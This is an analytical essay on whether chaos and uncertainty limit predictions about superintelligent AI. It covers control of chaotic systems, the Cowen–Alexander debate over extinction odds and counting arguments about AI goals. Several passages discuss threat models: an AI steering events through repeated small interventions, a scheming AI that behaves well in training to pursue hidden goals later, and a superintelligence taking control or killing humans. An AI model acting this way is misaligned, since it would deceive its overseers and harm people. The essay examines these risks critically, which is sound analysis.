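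This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that chaos makes a superintelligence impossible or harmless. It doesn't refute Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that particular skills have ceilings. A shared ceiling can even help the weaker side. If people can forecast the weather 10 days ahead and nobody could ever forecast it more than 15 days ahead, then no AI can have a large advantage in forecasting. But anyone reassured by this would have to show that a conflict with an AI would depend on such skills, and that people are already near the ceiling in them.

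A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected that the essay conflates whether an AI could know everything with whether it could greatly surpass us. The commenter argued that an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart people working together at 100 times human speed couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead, but would still have an enormous advantage over us.

### Playing around the chaos

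Heninger next raises the objection that some people are far better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, bring it under control and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They keep the ball away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic.

Heninger takes this as support, because the experts have to avoid what they can't predict. But he also writes that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that performs consistently well, and the professionals are a counterexample. The calculation limits how long a ball can bounce among three disks after a single launch. It doesn't limit how many points a real player can score, since a real player can hit the ball again every few seconds.

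Heninger replies that this makes for a boring game, and that some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, probably because the designers wanted to bring the chaos back. That's a fair point about pinball, and it suggests that chaos could matter in a conflict, where an opponent might deliberately close off the predictable routes. If nobody does, a planner can choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

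### Controlling a chaotic system

A planner who can't avoid a chaotic system may still be able to control it. Suppose a device could reset the pinball's course to within 0.1 mm after every bounce. In a nearly head-on collision, the error would grow to about half a millimeter before the next reset. The device could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely without ever predicting more than one bounce ahead.

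The writer Gwern, quoted by another reader of Understanding AI, argues that the sensitivity that makes a system hard to predict also lets a small push have a large effect. Speed, accuracy of prediction and strength of intervention can then substitute for one another. For example, the systems that hold the extremely chaotic plasma in place in fusion reactors are very fast but not very smart.

Simulations support this. Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of convection has a butterfly-shaped attractor, and its state normally switches between the two wings at irregular intervals. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes a controller that kept the state in one wing with small pushes. The pushes could be smaller when the controller planned further ahead, because the system's own dynamics had more time to amplify them. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) uses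 a version of the same model that moves chaotically for a while and then settles into steady rotation, either clockwise or counterclockwise. A controller kept it from settling with corrections of at most 0.055, although random disturbances could be as large as 0.080. The controller only had to keep the system out of those two steady states, not determine its exact path.

Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tried this on a simulated cyclone. Once an hour for three days, their controller took noisy observations of the storm, made a one-hour forecast and removed some water vapor from the lowest layer of air. The goal was to raise the pressure at the storm's center from about 955 to 960 hPa, which would weaken the storm. This worked in five of the six versions and failed in the one with the most restricted interventions.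 The area treated at any one time could be under 1,000 square kilometers, whereas an earlier study of ocean cooling had concluded that about 100,000 square kilometers would have to be cooled.

The experiment by Sawada and colleagues shows how an agent can steer a chaotic system toward a target with forecasts that reach only an hour ahead. The method isn't close to being usable on a real cyclone. The controller's forecasts came from the same model that generated the storm, and the interventions were equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25–50%, in places that kept changing. Sawada and colleagues say they haven't shown that cyclones are controllable.

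Heninger and Johnson accept that control is sometimes possible, provided the controller can act on the source of the uncertainty before the errors have grown too large. They infer that nobody could completely control a human brain, since that would take precise microscopic inputs inside the brain more than once a second. This is probably right, but someone who only wants a person to sign a contract doesn't need complete control, just as the controller of the convection model didn't need to choose an exact path.

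The conditions do rule out plans in which an AI nudges the world once and then does nothing more. Without continued contact, a controller soon loses control of a chaotic system, and other agents can counteract its influence in the meantime. An AI that wanted to steer events through chaos would need continuing access to them, and people may be able to notice that access or cut it off.

### What chaos leaves predictable

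Nobody can work out the logistic map's thousandth value from a starting value known to ten digits. But for almost any starting value, about 20% of the numbers in a long run will be above 0.9, and only about 6% will be between 0.45 and 0.55. Knowing the starting value doesn't improve this forecast. The map stretches small differences but also keeps folding the numbers back between 0 and 1, so errors can't grow forever.

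The same is true of weather and climate. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical records for that place. By then the forecast is about as far from the actual weather as another year's weather for the same date would be. The error doesn't grow much beyond that, because the atmosphere can reach only some states from a given July day. July in Chicago is warm because of the angle of the sun and the length of the day, regardless of the weather in January.

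The exact limit for weather is uncertain. In Lorenz's 1963 model, a forecaster can always forecast further ahead by measuring the initial conditions more accurately. But Tim Palmer, in Physics Today, points to a later paper in which Lorenz proposed that some fluids have a finite limit that better measurements can't extend. This can happen if errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose that measuring somewhat finer eddies adds one day to the forecast, the next refinement adds 0.6 days, the next 0.36, and so on. Then infinitely many refinements add only two and a half days in total.

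*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the usual estimate that weather can be predicted at most two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the actual weather of 2020 as closely as possible. The error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts were useful for 27.5 days by a common standard. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, since finding the starting states required knowing the outcome. The same starting states reduced a second model's errors by at most 21%, so some of the adjustment probably made up for GraphCast's own faults. Still, the ten-day figure is best read as a limit on present forecasts rather than a law of nature.

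Leaving out detail can improve a coarse forecast. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version for only 2.0. They argue that coarse training data omit the small, fast motions through which errors spread, while the model still learns the average effect of those motions. The 1-hour version also runs 24 times as often, which gives its mistakes more chances to accumulate. But they found the same pattern in a toy system where they could vary the time step and the amount of spatial detail separately.

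They warn that the missing detail may matter more for long-term climate models. Simple models that lack some of a system's variables can fail to reproduce its response to an outside influence, and forecasting climate change means predicting that response. More generally, Heninger and Johnson describe two cases in which even the statistics of a chaotic system are unpredictable. The statistics may change unpredictably over time, or the system may have several long-run behaviors, and the starting state determines which one occurs. The convection model that ends up rotating one way or the other is an example of the second case. A tiny error in the starting state can change the answer even to a question as coarse as whether it rotates clockwise or counterclockwise.

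Computational irreducibility, like chaos, can limit prediction. A forecaster can know the exact starting row of the cellular automata that Israeli and Goldenfeld studied in 2004, but at least one of the rules, rule 110, is computationally irreducible, so there is no shortcut to its later states. The predictable coarse version of rule 110 was trivial, but Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an irreducible system with a nontrivial one. Each cell in that system has a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow the simple rule 128, so a forecaster who ignores the letters can easily predict the digits.

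That example is artificial because the two halves never interact. In rule 146, the discarded details can keep affecting other details without limit, but they never affect which class a block falls into. Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse versions of the remaining 16 rules, and they didn't know whether this was for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason. So there is no guarantee that a useful coarse description exists.

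### Predictions by an AI and predictions about it

Debates about chaos often run together what an AI could predict about the world and what we can predict about the AI. One reader of Understanding AI argued that no AI will ever forecast the weather or the stock market much further ahead than we can, and gave this as a reason to doubt that superhuman AI will arrive soon. But a limit on an AI's forecasts is not evidence about when someone will build it. (The reader also had a more relevant reason, that the errors of language models accumulate as they write.)

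A system may predict what will happen better or worse than we can. Stockfish predicts the course of a chess game far better than we do, and we can't predict its moves. A thermostat predicts nothing, but we can predict the temperature of the room. Neither we nor a professional pinball player can predict where the ball will be in a minute, but we can both expect the player to get a high score.

Chaos makes an agent's detailed actions harder for us to foresee, because the agent has to respond to events that nobody can foresee. Where the cyclone controller removed water vapor on the third day depended on what the storm had done by then. Whether we can predict the result depends on whether the agent can correct errors faster than they grow. Someone who forecasts that an AI will get what it wants therefore has to assume that it can observe and intervene often enough, but not that it can foresee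 everything.

Heninger and Johnson derive one prediction about AI from the limits on what an AI can predict. Any agent can plan more easily in a less chaotic world, so they expect intelligent agents with many different goals to make their surroundings more regular, as people do when they replace wild forests with rows of trees. They present this as a possible example of instrumental convergence. There are exceptions, since people also build dice and pinball machines, and an agent in a conflict may want to be unpredictable to its opponents. The tendency is plausible, but the prediction leaves open whether a more orderly world would have any place for people.

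## The dispute between Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander over what uncertainty implies

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog Marginal Revolution that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radically new technology, so predictions that AI will kill everyone shouldn't impress us much. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that Cowen was treating ignorance as a reason to feel safe.

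### Cowen's argument

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, a reprint of the post, Cowen says that most living Americans have never experienced truly radical technological change, and that AI will change that. He compares AI to the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea of what was coming, and Cowen thinks nobody today can predict even the medium-term results of AI.

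Cowen concludes that we should adopt "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. On this view, existential risk from AI (the risk that it kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) is a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". He also warns that arguing about the future makes people gloomier, because it is easier to describe how everything could blow up than how a complicated society will hold together.

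Cowen anticipates being asked whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the quiet period is ending anyway, so we should at least get something for the upheaval. He argues that AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American dominance, whereas waiting could mean getting a Chinese version of the same problem. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", although he favors work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

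Cowen makes a coarse prediction himself in the post, that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. He also says your "inner Hayekian" should pull you away from worrying about AI doom. But Hayek's case for pattern predictions supports only Cowen's doubts about detailed scenarios. It doesn't settle whether extinction is part of a predictable pattern.

### Alexander's charge

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander describes the fallacy as reasoning that because we have no idea how things will go, they will be fine. He couldn't work out the strongest version of Cowen's argument, so he tested several on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

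Cowen may mean that we should assume a danger is absent until somebody proves it exists. But we would worry about the starship even though nobody could prove it was hostile. Alexander recalls doctors saying early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Or Cowen may mean that things very rarely kill off humanity, so we should start from a very low base rate. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* argues explicitly that human extinction has never happened, so any estimate should start from zero. Alexander replies that the base rate depends on what you count. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, but he says that a more intelligent species has replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human evolution, and wiped it out every time.

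A standard formula shows how much this matters. If something has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, and you initially thought every underlying rate equally likely, the probability that it happens next time is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The inventions give 1/102, or about 1%, and the successor species give 13/14, or about 93%. Neither comparison is very good. Nobody could have lived to record an invention that killed everyone, and no species of early human designed its successor or could test it first. To choose between the two comparisons, we need to know which features of AI matter, which people were already arguing about.

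### Counting scenarios

Alexander's remaining reading, the closest to Cowen's words, is that if extinction is one of 100 possible outcomes, its chance is only 1%. He objects that this assumes the outcomes are equally specific and equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than a story in which their religion requires them to give one civilization gingerbread every 555 galactic years. Under this method, adding another hundred harmless stories to the list would halve the estimated risk.

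Suppose, though, that someone really has listed 100 equally likely scenarios, and that everyone dies in 30 of them. Each fatal scenario has a 1% chance, so it is right to call each one a distant possibility. But they exclude one another, so the chance that one of them happens is

$$30 \times 0.01 = 0.3.$$

Each of the 70 scenarios in which people survive is just as unlikely. Even if we know that no scenario has more than a 1% chance, the chance of extinction could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on how many of the scenarios are fatal.

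Cowen is right that specific scenarios are unlikely, but he wrongly treats "existential risk from AI" as one specific scenario when it is a class of scenarios.

It doesn't follow that the risk is high. The rule of giving equal probability to possibilities you can't choose between, known as the principle of indifference, gives different answers for different partitions:

| How someone divides the possible futures | Chance of extinction if the classes are equally likely |
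|---|---|
| Extinction or survival | 50% |
| Extinction, a bad future with survivors, little change, or a good future | 25% |
| 100 scenarios, 30 of them fatal | 30% |
| 100 scenarios, 1 of them fatal | 1% |

Making the classes equally specific doesn't always help, because there can be more than one way to measure specificity. Suppose you know only that a 100-kilometer drive takes between one and two hours. If all times are equally likely, the chance that it takes less than an hour and a half is 50%. But the average speed must then be between 50 and 100 km/h, and if all speeds are equally likely, the chance is 67%.

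Alexander has the same problem near the end of his post. He writes that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a 50% probability. That's reasonable for one meaningless sentence, but someone who knew nothing about AI would be equally ignorant about whether it will kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little. These can't all have a 50% chance, because at most one of them can happen. Alexander uses the rule to argue that anyone with a number other than 50% needs to give reasons, though he doesn't rely on it for his own estimate, which was then 33%. The demand is fair, but it also applies to someone who says 50%.

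### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered Cowen's post almost line by line. He shares Cowen's enthusiasm for most technology, including AI at the level of GPT-4, but thinks that AI more capable than people would be different in kind.

Mowshowitz argues that people could have predicted some of the effects of fire and industry. Someone who saw the first people use fire could have guessed that humans would come to dominate the Earth, often at the expense of other animals. Early in the Industrial Revolution, someone could have guessed that the countries that mastered industry would dominate those that didn't. These guesses are easy to make in hindsight, and he doesn't show that many people made them at the time. He argues similarly that if we create something smarter and faster than us that can copy itself, it will probably take control of the future,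 whichever route it takes.

This is the right kind of answer to Cowen, because it gives a reason for the change of level. The mechanism is steering, so the forecast depends, as in chess, on the size of the AI's advantage and on its goals. On goals, Mowshowitz says that most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible values of advanced minds, would be worthless by human standards. This is another argument from counting, and it needs a reason to think that the possibilities he counts are about equally likely.

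### Stronger grounds for Cowen's view

Cowen can still have a case without inferring that a class of scenarios is unlikely because each scenario in it is unlikely. He mocks a "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". If an argument needs nine steps and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 39% chance of being right. At 80% a step, the chance is 13%. David Hume similarly warned in his essay "Of Commerce" that something always happens to upset a long chain of reasoning.

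This is a good reason to distrust any single detailed story of doom. But the conclusion can be true even if the argument fails, since there may be other routes to it. Two independent routes with a 13% chance each give about 25% together. Mowshowitz says his worry doesn't depend on a complex chain. The argument that things will go well may also have many steps, so multiplying probabilities doesn't favor either side until someone has written out both arguments.

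Forecasts of doom also have a poor record. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for example, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the following decade. Failures like this are evidence that people who foresee catastrophe tend to overestimate it. This evidence doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the possible futures, but it is weaker for extinction, for the same reason that the record of past inventions is.

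According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), Cowen argues that people worried about AI risk need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state in response to a risk that is far from certain. He has asked for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, like those for epidemics and climate change. In 2025 he praised a critique of the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Alexander had helped write, and said that its authors should have submitted their work to a journal.

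A model would force people to state their assumptions, and reviewers might well have caught the errors earlier. But parts of the question don't suit equations. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion in detail, while nobody has a comparable model of whether a government will decide to build a bomb. The lack of a model is a reason to be less confident in any estimate, and this applies equally to low ones.

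### A bet on the end of the world

By 2026 Cowen was instead challenging people worried about AI to make forecasts that an investor could use, the journalist Matthew Yglesias reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). Yglesias answers that their advice has mostly been optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will transform the world and that it may then kill everyone, and only the first belief is much use to an investor.

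A few days later, Cowen (2026) linked in *Wednesday assorted links* to the argument that interest rates would be extremely high if people expected AI to bring either great wealth or extinction. Either expectation should raise rates. A lender who thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will be dead within ten years should want about 2.3 percentage points more interest a year, because the loan is worthless to the lender if that happens. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which also raises rates. High rates would therefore suggest that investors expect one of the two extremes without showing which, while low rates would suggest that they expect neither, though investors can be wrong.

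Cowen has become more willing to make coarse predictions about AI. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a talk in which he expects AI to raise economic growth only from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, because of human bottlenecks. Over 30 years, that would make the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise be. In a column that summer, Cowen answered "Not much" to the question of what could stop or significantly slow AI.

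The growth forecast is hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism, since it rules out both extinction and an economic explosion. But the argument for it is better than the one from 2023 because it includes a mechanism. If slow institutions and scarce human labor hold AI back, growth may stay modest no matter what AI systems can do. We can test that claim by asking whether AI could work around those bottlenecks.

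Alexander's estimate has fallen since 2023. In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he puts the chance of doom at about 20%, and admits that he may be attached to the number because it sounds neither too high nor too low. The figure also depends on what counts as doom. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs beyond human control will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, for instance by a dictatorship or a nuclear war. Together these come to

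$$0.2 + (0.8 \times 0.3) = 0.44.$$

Alexander's opponent in the autumn of 2026 was the psychologist Steven Pinker. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) puts Alexander's published estimates at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire of their quarrel, credits Pinker with calling such figures "moods with decimal points". People who have to choose a policy can't avoid judging roughly how likely the outcomes are, even though such estimates are certainly imprecise.

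### Choosing a policy without a reliable number

*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy, and asks whether governments should halt progress over risks they can't quantify. But the benefits of continuing AI progress also lie in that unpredictable future. Cowen himself says society can't keep things as they are, so uncertainty can't be a reason to prefer the status quo.

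Some choices don't require a precise estimate. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk from AI, and its downsides are as bad as a 0.01% chance of extinction. The policy is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both support it. If the downsides are as bad as a 0.5% chance of extinction, the risk must be above 5%, and the two will disagree.

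Safety research is probably a cheap response to uncertainty. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he doesn't know how worried to be and the stakes are so high. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) notes that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. Cowen's support for safety research fits this reasoning.

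A long pause in AI development is much more expensive. Alexander guesses that during a 30-year pause there would be a 15% chance of humanity destroying itself in other ways, with 5% each for biological weapons, nuclear weapons and social decline. If AI carries a 20% risk without the pause, then the pause improves the odds of survival only if it reduces that risk to $r$, where

$$0.85(1-r) > 0.8.$$

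So $r$ would have to be below about 6%. For a five-year pause, it would have to be below about 18% if the other dangers are spread evenly over time. Both calculations understate the case for pausing, because some of the other dangers would remain if AI development continued. Alexander thinks a 30-year pause would probably still be worth it, and calls shorter ones "no-brainers".

Cowen's objection that rivals wouldn't stop applies to pauses of any length. According to the subtitle of his March 2026 Free Press column, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race," America's enemies won't put the brakes on. Alexander gives a 15% chance that negotiations with China would produce a well-designed pause if the US sought them now, and about a 40% chance that the two countries will agree to one before it is too late.

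## The melting ice cube and the claim that extinction is an easy prediction

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like today's, everyone on Earth will die. In their view, whether we would survive is an easy call, meaning a question about the future that has a predictable answer if you look at it from the right angle. They don't claim to know when everyone would die, who would build the AI or how it would kill us, and they call such questions hard calls.

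Yudkowsky and Soares offer two analogies in their introduction. If you buy a lottery ticket tomorrow, nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you almost certainly won't win. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but the ice will melt. In half of physics, they write, "we know where almost all paths lead". Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, likes the distinction but objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law, which is probably more certainty than Yudkowsky and Soares have.

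### The steps of the argument

The book's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The laws of physics allow machines to become better than people at predicting and steering events, so if people keep trying, someone will eventually build such a machine.
2. Engineers don't design the mind of a modern AI. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the system does well at its task, and nobody understands the result.
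3. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also gives it something like wants, because pursuing goals persistently is a good way to succeed.
4. Those wants will be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".
5. Whatever a superintelligence wants, people won't be the best means to it, and we occupy matter and energy that it could use.
6. It would win a conflict with us.
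7. Developers get one try, because they can test their methods only on AIs that are too weak to kill everyone.

Mowshowitz, who goes through the book in his *Book Review*, agrees with most of this but would add "probably" before "dies".

The change of level happens within the fourth step. Nobody can predict what the AI will want, yet we can be almost sure that it won't want what we want. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a fictional chatbot called Mink, which Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Mink's developers train it to keep users chatting. In the simplest version of the story, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat, with constant delight, around the clock. With one minor complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills all humans. With a modest one, it turns out that strings like "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp" satisfy it more than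 any conversation, and with a big one it prefers partners who are angry. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many complications at once. Nobody could guess which ones, but every version is terrible for people. (In the simplest version people do survive, though, so Mink is a better illustration of "terrible for people" than of "everyone dies".)

### Why the ticket loses and the ice melts

A lottery where players choose 6 numbers out of 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations. We can call a ticket a bad bet because we also know that the operators use well-mixed balls, which make every combination equally likely. The odds are different for someone who can influence the draw. Eddie Tipton, who ran computer security for an association of US state lotteries, secretly added code to its number generators that let him predict the winning numbers on certain dates, and his associates claimed several jackpots.

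The ice cube melts because heat flows from the water to the ice until both have the same temperature. This equilibrium is an attractor, and averaging over an enormous number of molecules makes the outcome reliable. We can calculate whether all the ice will melt. Melting 20 grams of ice takes about 6,700 joules, which 200 grams of water at 80°C can supply by cooling 8 degrees. But if you put 200 grams of ice into 200 grams of water at 50°C in an insulated flask, about 75 grams of ice will never melt.

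The two analogies support different parts of the argument. The lottery corresponds to the claim that training will miss our values, which requires some knowledge of how training selects an AI's goals. The ice cube corresponds to the claim that AIs with very different goals would all do the same thing to us. Adler, in a review with the same title as the book, explains easy calls as equilibria that a system reaches whatever path it takes. For this to apply to AI, something must push many different systems toward one outcome. Instrumental convergence is a plausible candidate, since more energy and fewer rivals would help with almost any goal, and there are theorems about when this holds. But the push would come from the AI's choices rather than from a physical process like heat flow, so it would fail if the AI's goals were modest or if the AI cared about people.

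Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found about a dozen examples. They include predictions that Stockfish will beat you at chess, that future chess programs won't throw away their queens (as of 1975), and that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her plane was destroyed in 1972. Vulović survived, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a reason for hope. These predictions depend on quite different mechanisms, so being right about lottery tickets and chess doesn't give anyone a track record of predicting AIs' goals.

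### Ice cream

The book's main reason for expecting training to miss its target is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but it produced hunger, lust, a desire for status and many other drives rather than a simple desire for as many descendants as possible. People with those drives now use contraception and join monasteries. Aliens who watched our ancestors millions of years ago could hardly have predicted that we would prefer ice cream to all the foods then available.

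This can happen because selection keeps traits that work in the current environment, and a trait that goes along with reproduction in one environment may not do so in another. But the aliens might well have predicted that we would like energy-rich food, and probably that it would be sweet and fatty, even though they couldn't have predicted ice cream. For AI, the important question is whether concern for people would be like our taste for energy-rich food, which survived the change of environment, or like maximizing descendants, which most people never wanted.

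In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the analogy. (The three founded Mechanize, which sells training tasks to AI developers and aims to automate work. The worldwide halt that the book calls for would end its business, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but not to dismiss them.) They point out that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it is more like learning in a brain. A child raised in a culture where everyone thinks it is immoral to lend money at interest will very likely come to think so too.

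A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that developers don't control those connections individually. They choose a measure of success and a simple rule for updating the network, both of which would easily fit into DNA, and then see what works. The commenter is right that developers specify little by hand, but leaves out the training data. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, and evolution had no way to put anything comparable into a genome. The data make it more likely that an AI will have recognizably human concepts and habits, though not necessarily good ones, since people have also written a great deal about deceiving and killing each other.

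### Counting goals

The book also seems to make a more general argument. According to *IABIED Misc. Discussion Thread*, the book argues on page 82 that only a narrow subset of possible preferences would lead a superintelligence to build a future full of happy, free people, so we should expect it to build something else. The thread replies that a narrow target is easier to miss, but this isn't enough to show that developers will miss it.

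Let $p(g)$ be the probability that training produces the goal $g$. The chance of a fatal goal is then

$$P(\text{fatal}) = \sum_{g \text{ fatal}} p(g).$$

The chance that training produces a fatal goal can differ from the fraction of possible goals that are fatal, because some goals may be more likely than others. Suppose there are a million possible goals and only one is safe. If training makes the safe goal a thousand times as likely as each of the others, the chance of getting it is about 0.1%. If the factor is a million, the chance is about 50%, and if it is a billion, about 99.9%. We therefore can't infer the risk from a count of goals without also estimating how strongly training favors the safe ones.

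Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against such arguments before the book appeared, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a post on the blog AI Optimists. The post disputes the claim that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. The argument for this claim is that many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, while only a few specific ones lead it to behave well sincerely.

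Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ ways to assign an answer to every problem. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of these get all 992 examples right, and almost all of those do very badly on the remaining problems. Counting therefore predicts that the network would memorize the examples and learn nothing about addition, yet such networks do learn to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad solutions aren't hard to find, either. They deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data, and many of these were close to the good network that ordinary training finds.

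Belrose and Pope also object that the result depends on how you divide the possibilities, as with the estimates of extinction risk that Alexander and Cowen disputed. A post from May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. If an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, the chance that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether you pick the chord by its endpoints, by a point along a radius or by its midpoint.

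One commenter on the post argued that this makes little difference for AI, because friendly goals are rare on almost any way of counting unless you build in a lot of very specific information. The author replied with the example of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of those animals would have legs (most would be blobs of brain), yet evolution produces legs easily. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to those of creationists, who calculate that working proteins are too rare to find at random. Neither natural selection nor gradient descent searches at random. The commenter is right that a friendly AI requires specific information, but training is for supplying such information. The disagreement is over whether developers can supply the right information, which counting can't settle.

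### Counting programs

Defenders of counting arguments replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training sets a network's parameters, and many settings can compute the same answers. Suppose for simplicity that a network is a program of 1,000 bits. If the rule for addition takes 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so $2^{900}$ programs add correctly. If memorizing the examples takes 600 bits, only $2^{400}$ programs do that. Programs that use the simple rule far outnumber those that memorize, so this count correctly predicts that networks learn to add.

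Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the same method of counting still favors bad goals. A program that pursues whatever goal is stored in it can take fewer bits to write than one that spells out "be helpful", and almost anything could be stored there. A capable AI with nearly any of those goals would have a reason to give the right answers during training, so training wouldn't remove the goal. This is a better argument than the one in the parody, but it assumes the AI understands its situation well enough to scheme. Byrnes accepts that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if scheming isn't a realistic possibility.

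Belrose and Pope would also deny that an AI stores its goal in a separate place. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable parts. In their view, an AI's "goals" are just patterns in its behavior, which we can predict from the behavior in its training data. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less. That number needs much more support than they give it. If counting arguments provide no evidence, rejecting them leaves the probability unchanged. Their positive reasons take up only a few lines. One is that networks favor functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer would have to change its behavior suddenly.

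A small experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which another commenter cites, offers some evidence for both sides. They trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of learning to get the coin. But when the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the AI learned to get it, even though an astronomical number of strange goals would also have fitted the revised levels. So training can produce the wrong goal, and a little well-chosen data can correct it, at least when the experimenters can see the mistake and the AI is too simple to hide it.

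### From different goals to fatal ones

An AI whose goals differ from ours may not kill us. People's goals also differ, and most strangers don't kill each other. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to show that a superintelligence wouldn't leave us alone. They argue that it could build better workers, trading partners and pets than us, and could put our atoms to better use. Mowshowitz adds that people might set off nuclear weapons or build a rival superintelligence.

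These are good reasons to fear an AI that places no value at all on human life. An AI that valued it slightly might spare us, because the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and an AI that could collect the rest would give up very little. Far more possible sets of goals include at least a slight concern for people than match ours exactly. Defenders of the book can answer that the slight concern might be for something that resembles people, which the AI could then make with fewer resources, as Mink does with its chat partners. That might happen, but it is a further claim about the AI's goals, and the unpredictability of those goals doesn't support it.

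A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay thought the argument about alien preferences was a distraction, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous. This seems right, since a dictator with ordinary human desires can do enormous harm. But most dictators want living subjects, so "loss of freedom" would describe the danger better than "certain extinction."

### Endpoints and paths

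Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints." Barnett had objected to this idea in the 2024 discussion where he questioned the chess analogy, arguing that forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach. Other participants responded with cases where the endpoint is easier to predict, including climate compared with weather.

One example was that chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction even when the intermediate stages are hard to observe. Barnett agreed, but said that in chemistry there are strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect an equilibrium. He had seen no compelling argument that the world after AGI would settle into a specific, easily predicted state that hardly depends on how people develop the technology. Someone who did show this would still need to show that everyone is dead in that state. Even when chemists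 know which state is stable, it may take a very long time to reach. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice.

Another example was a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is

$$2^{-60} \approx 9 \times 10^{-19},$$

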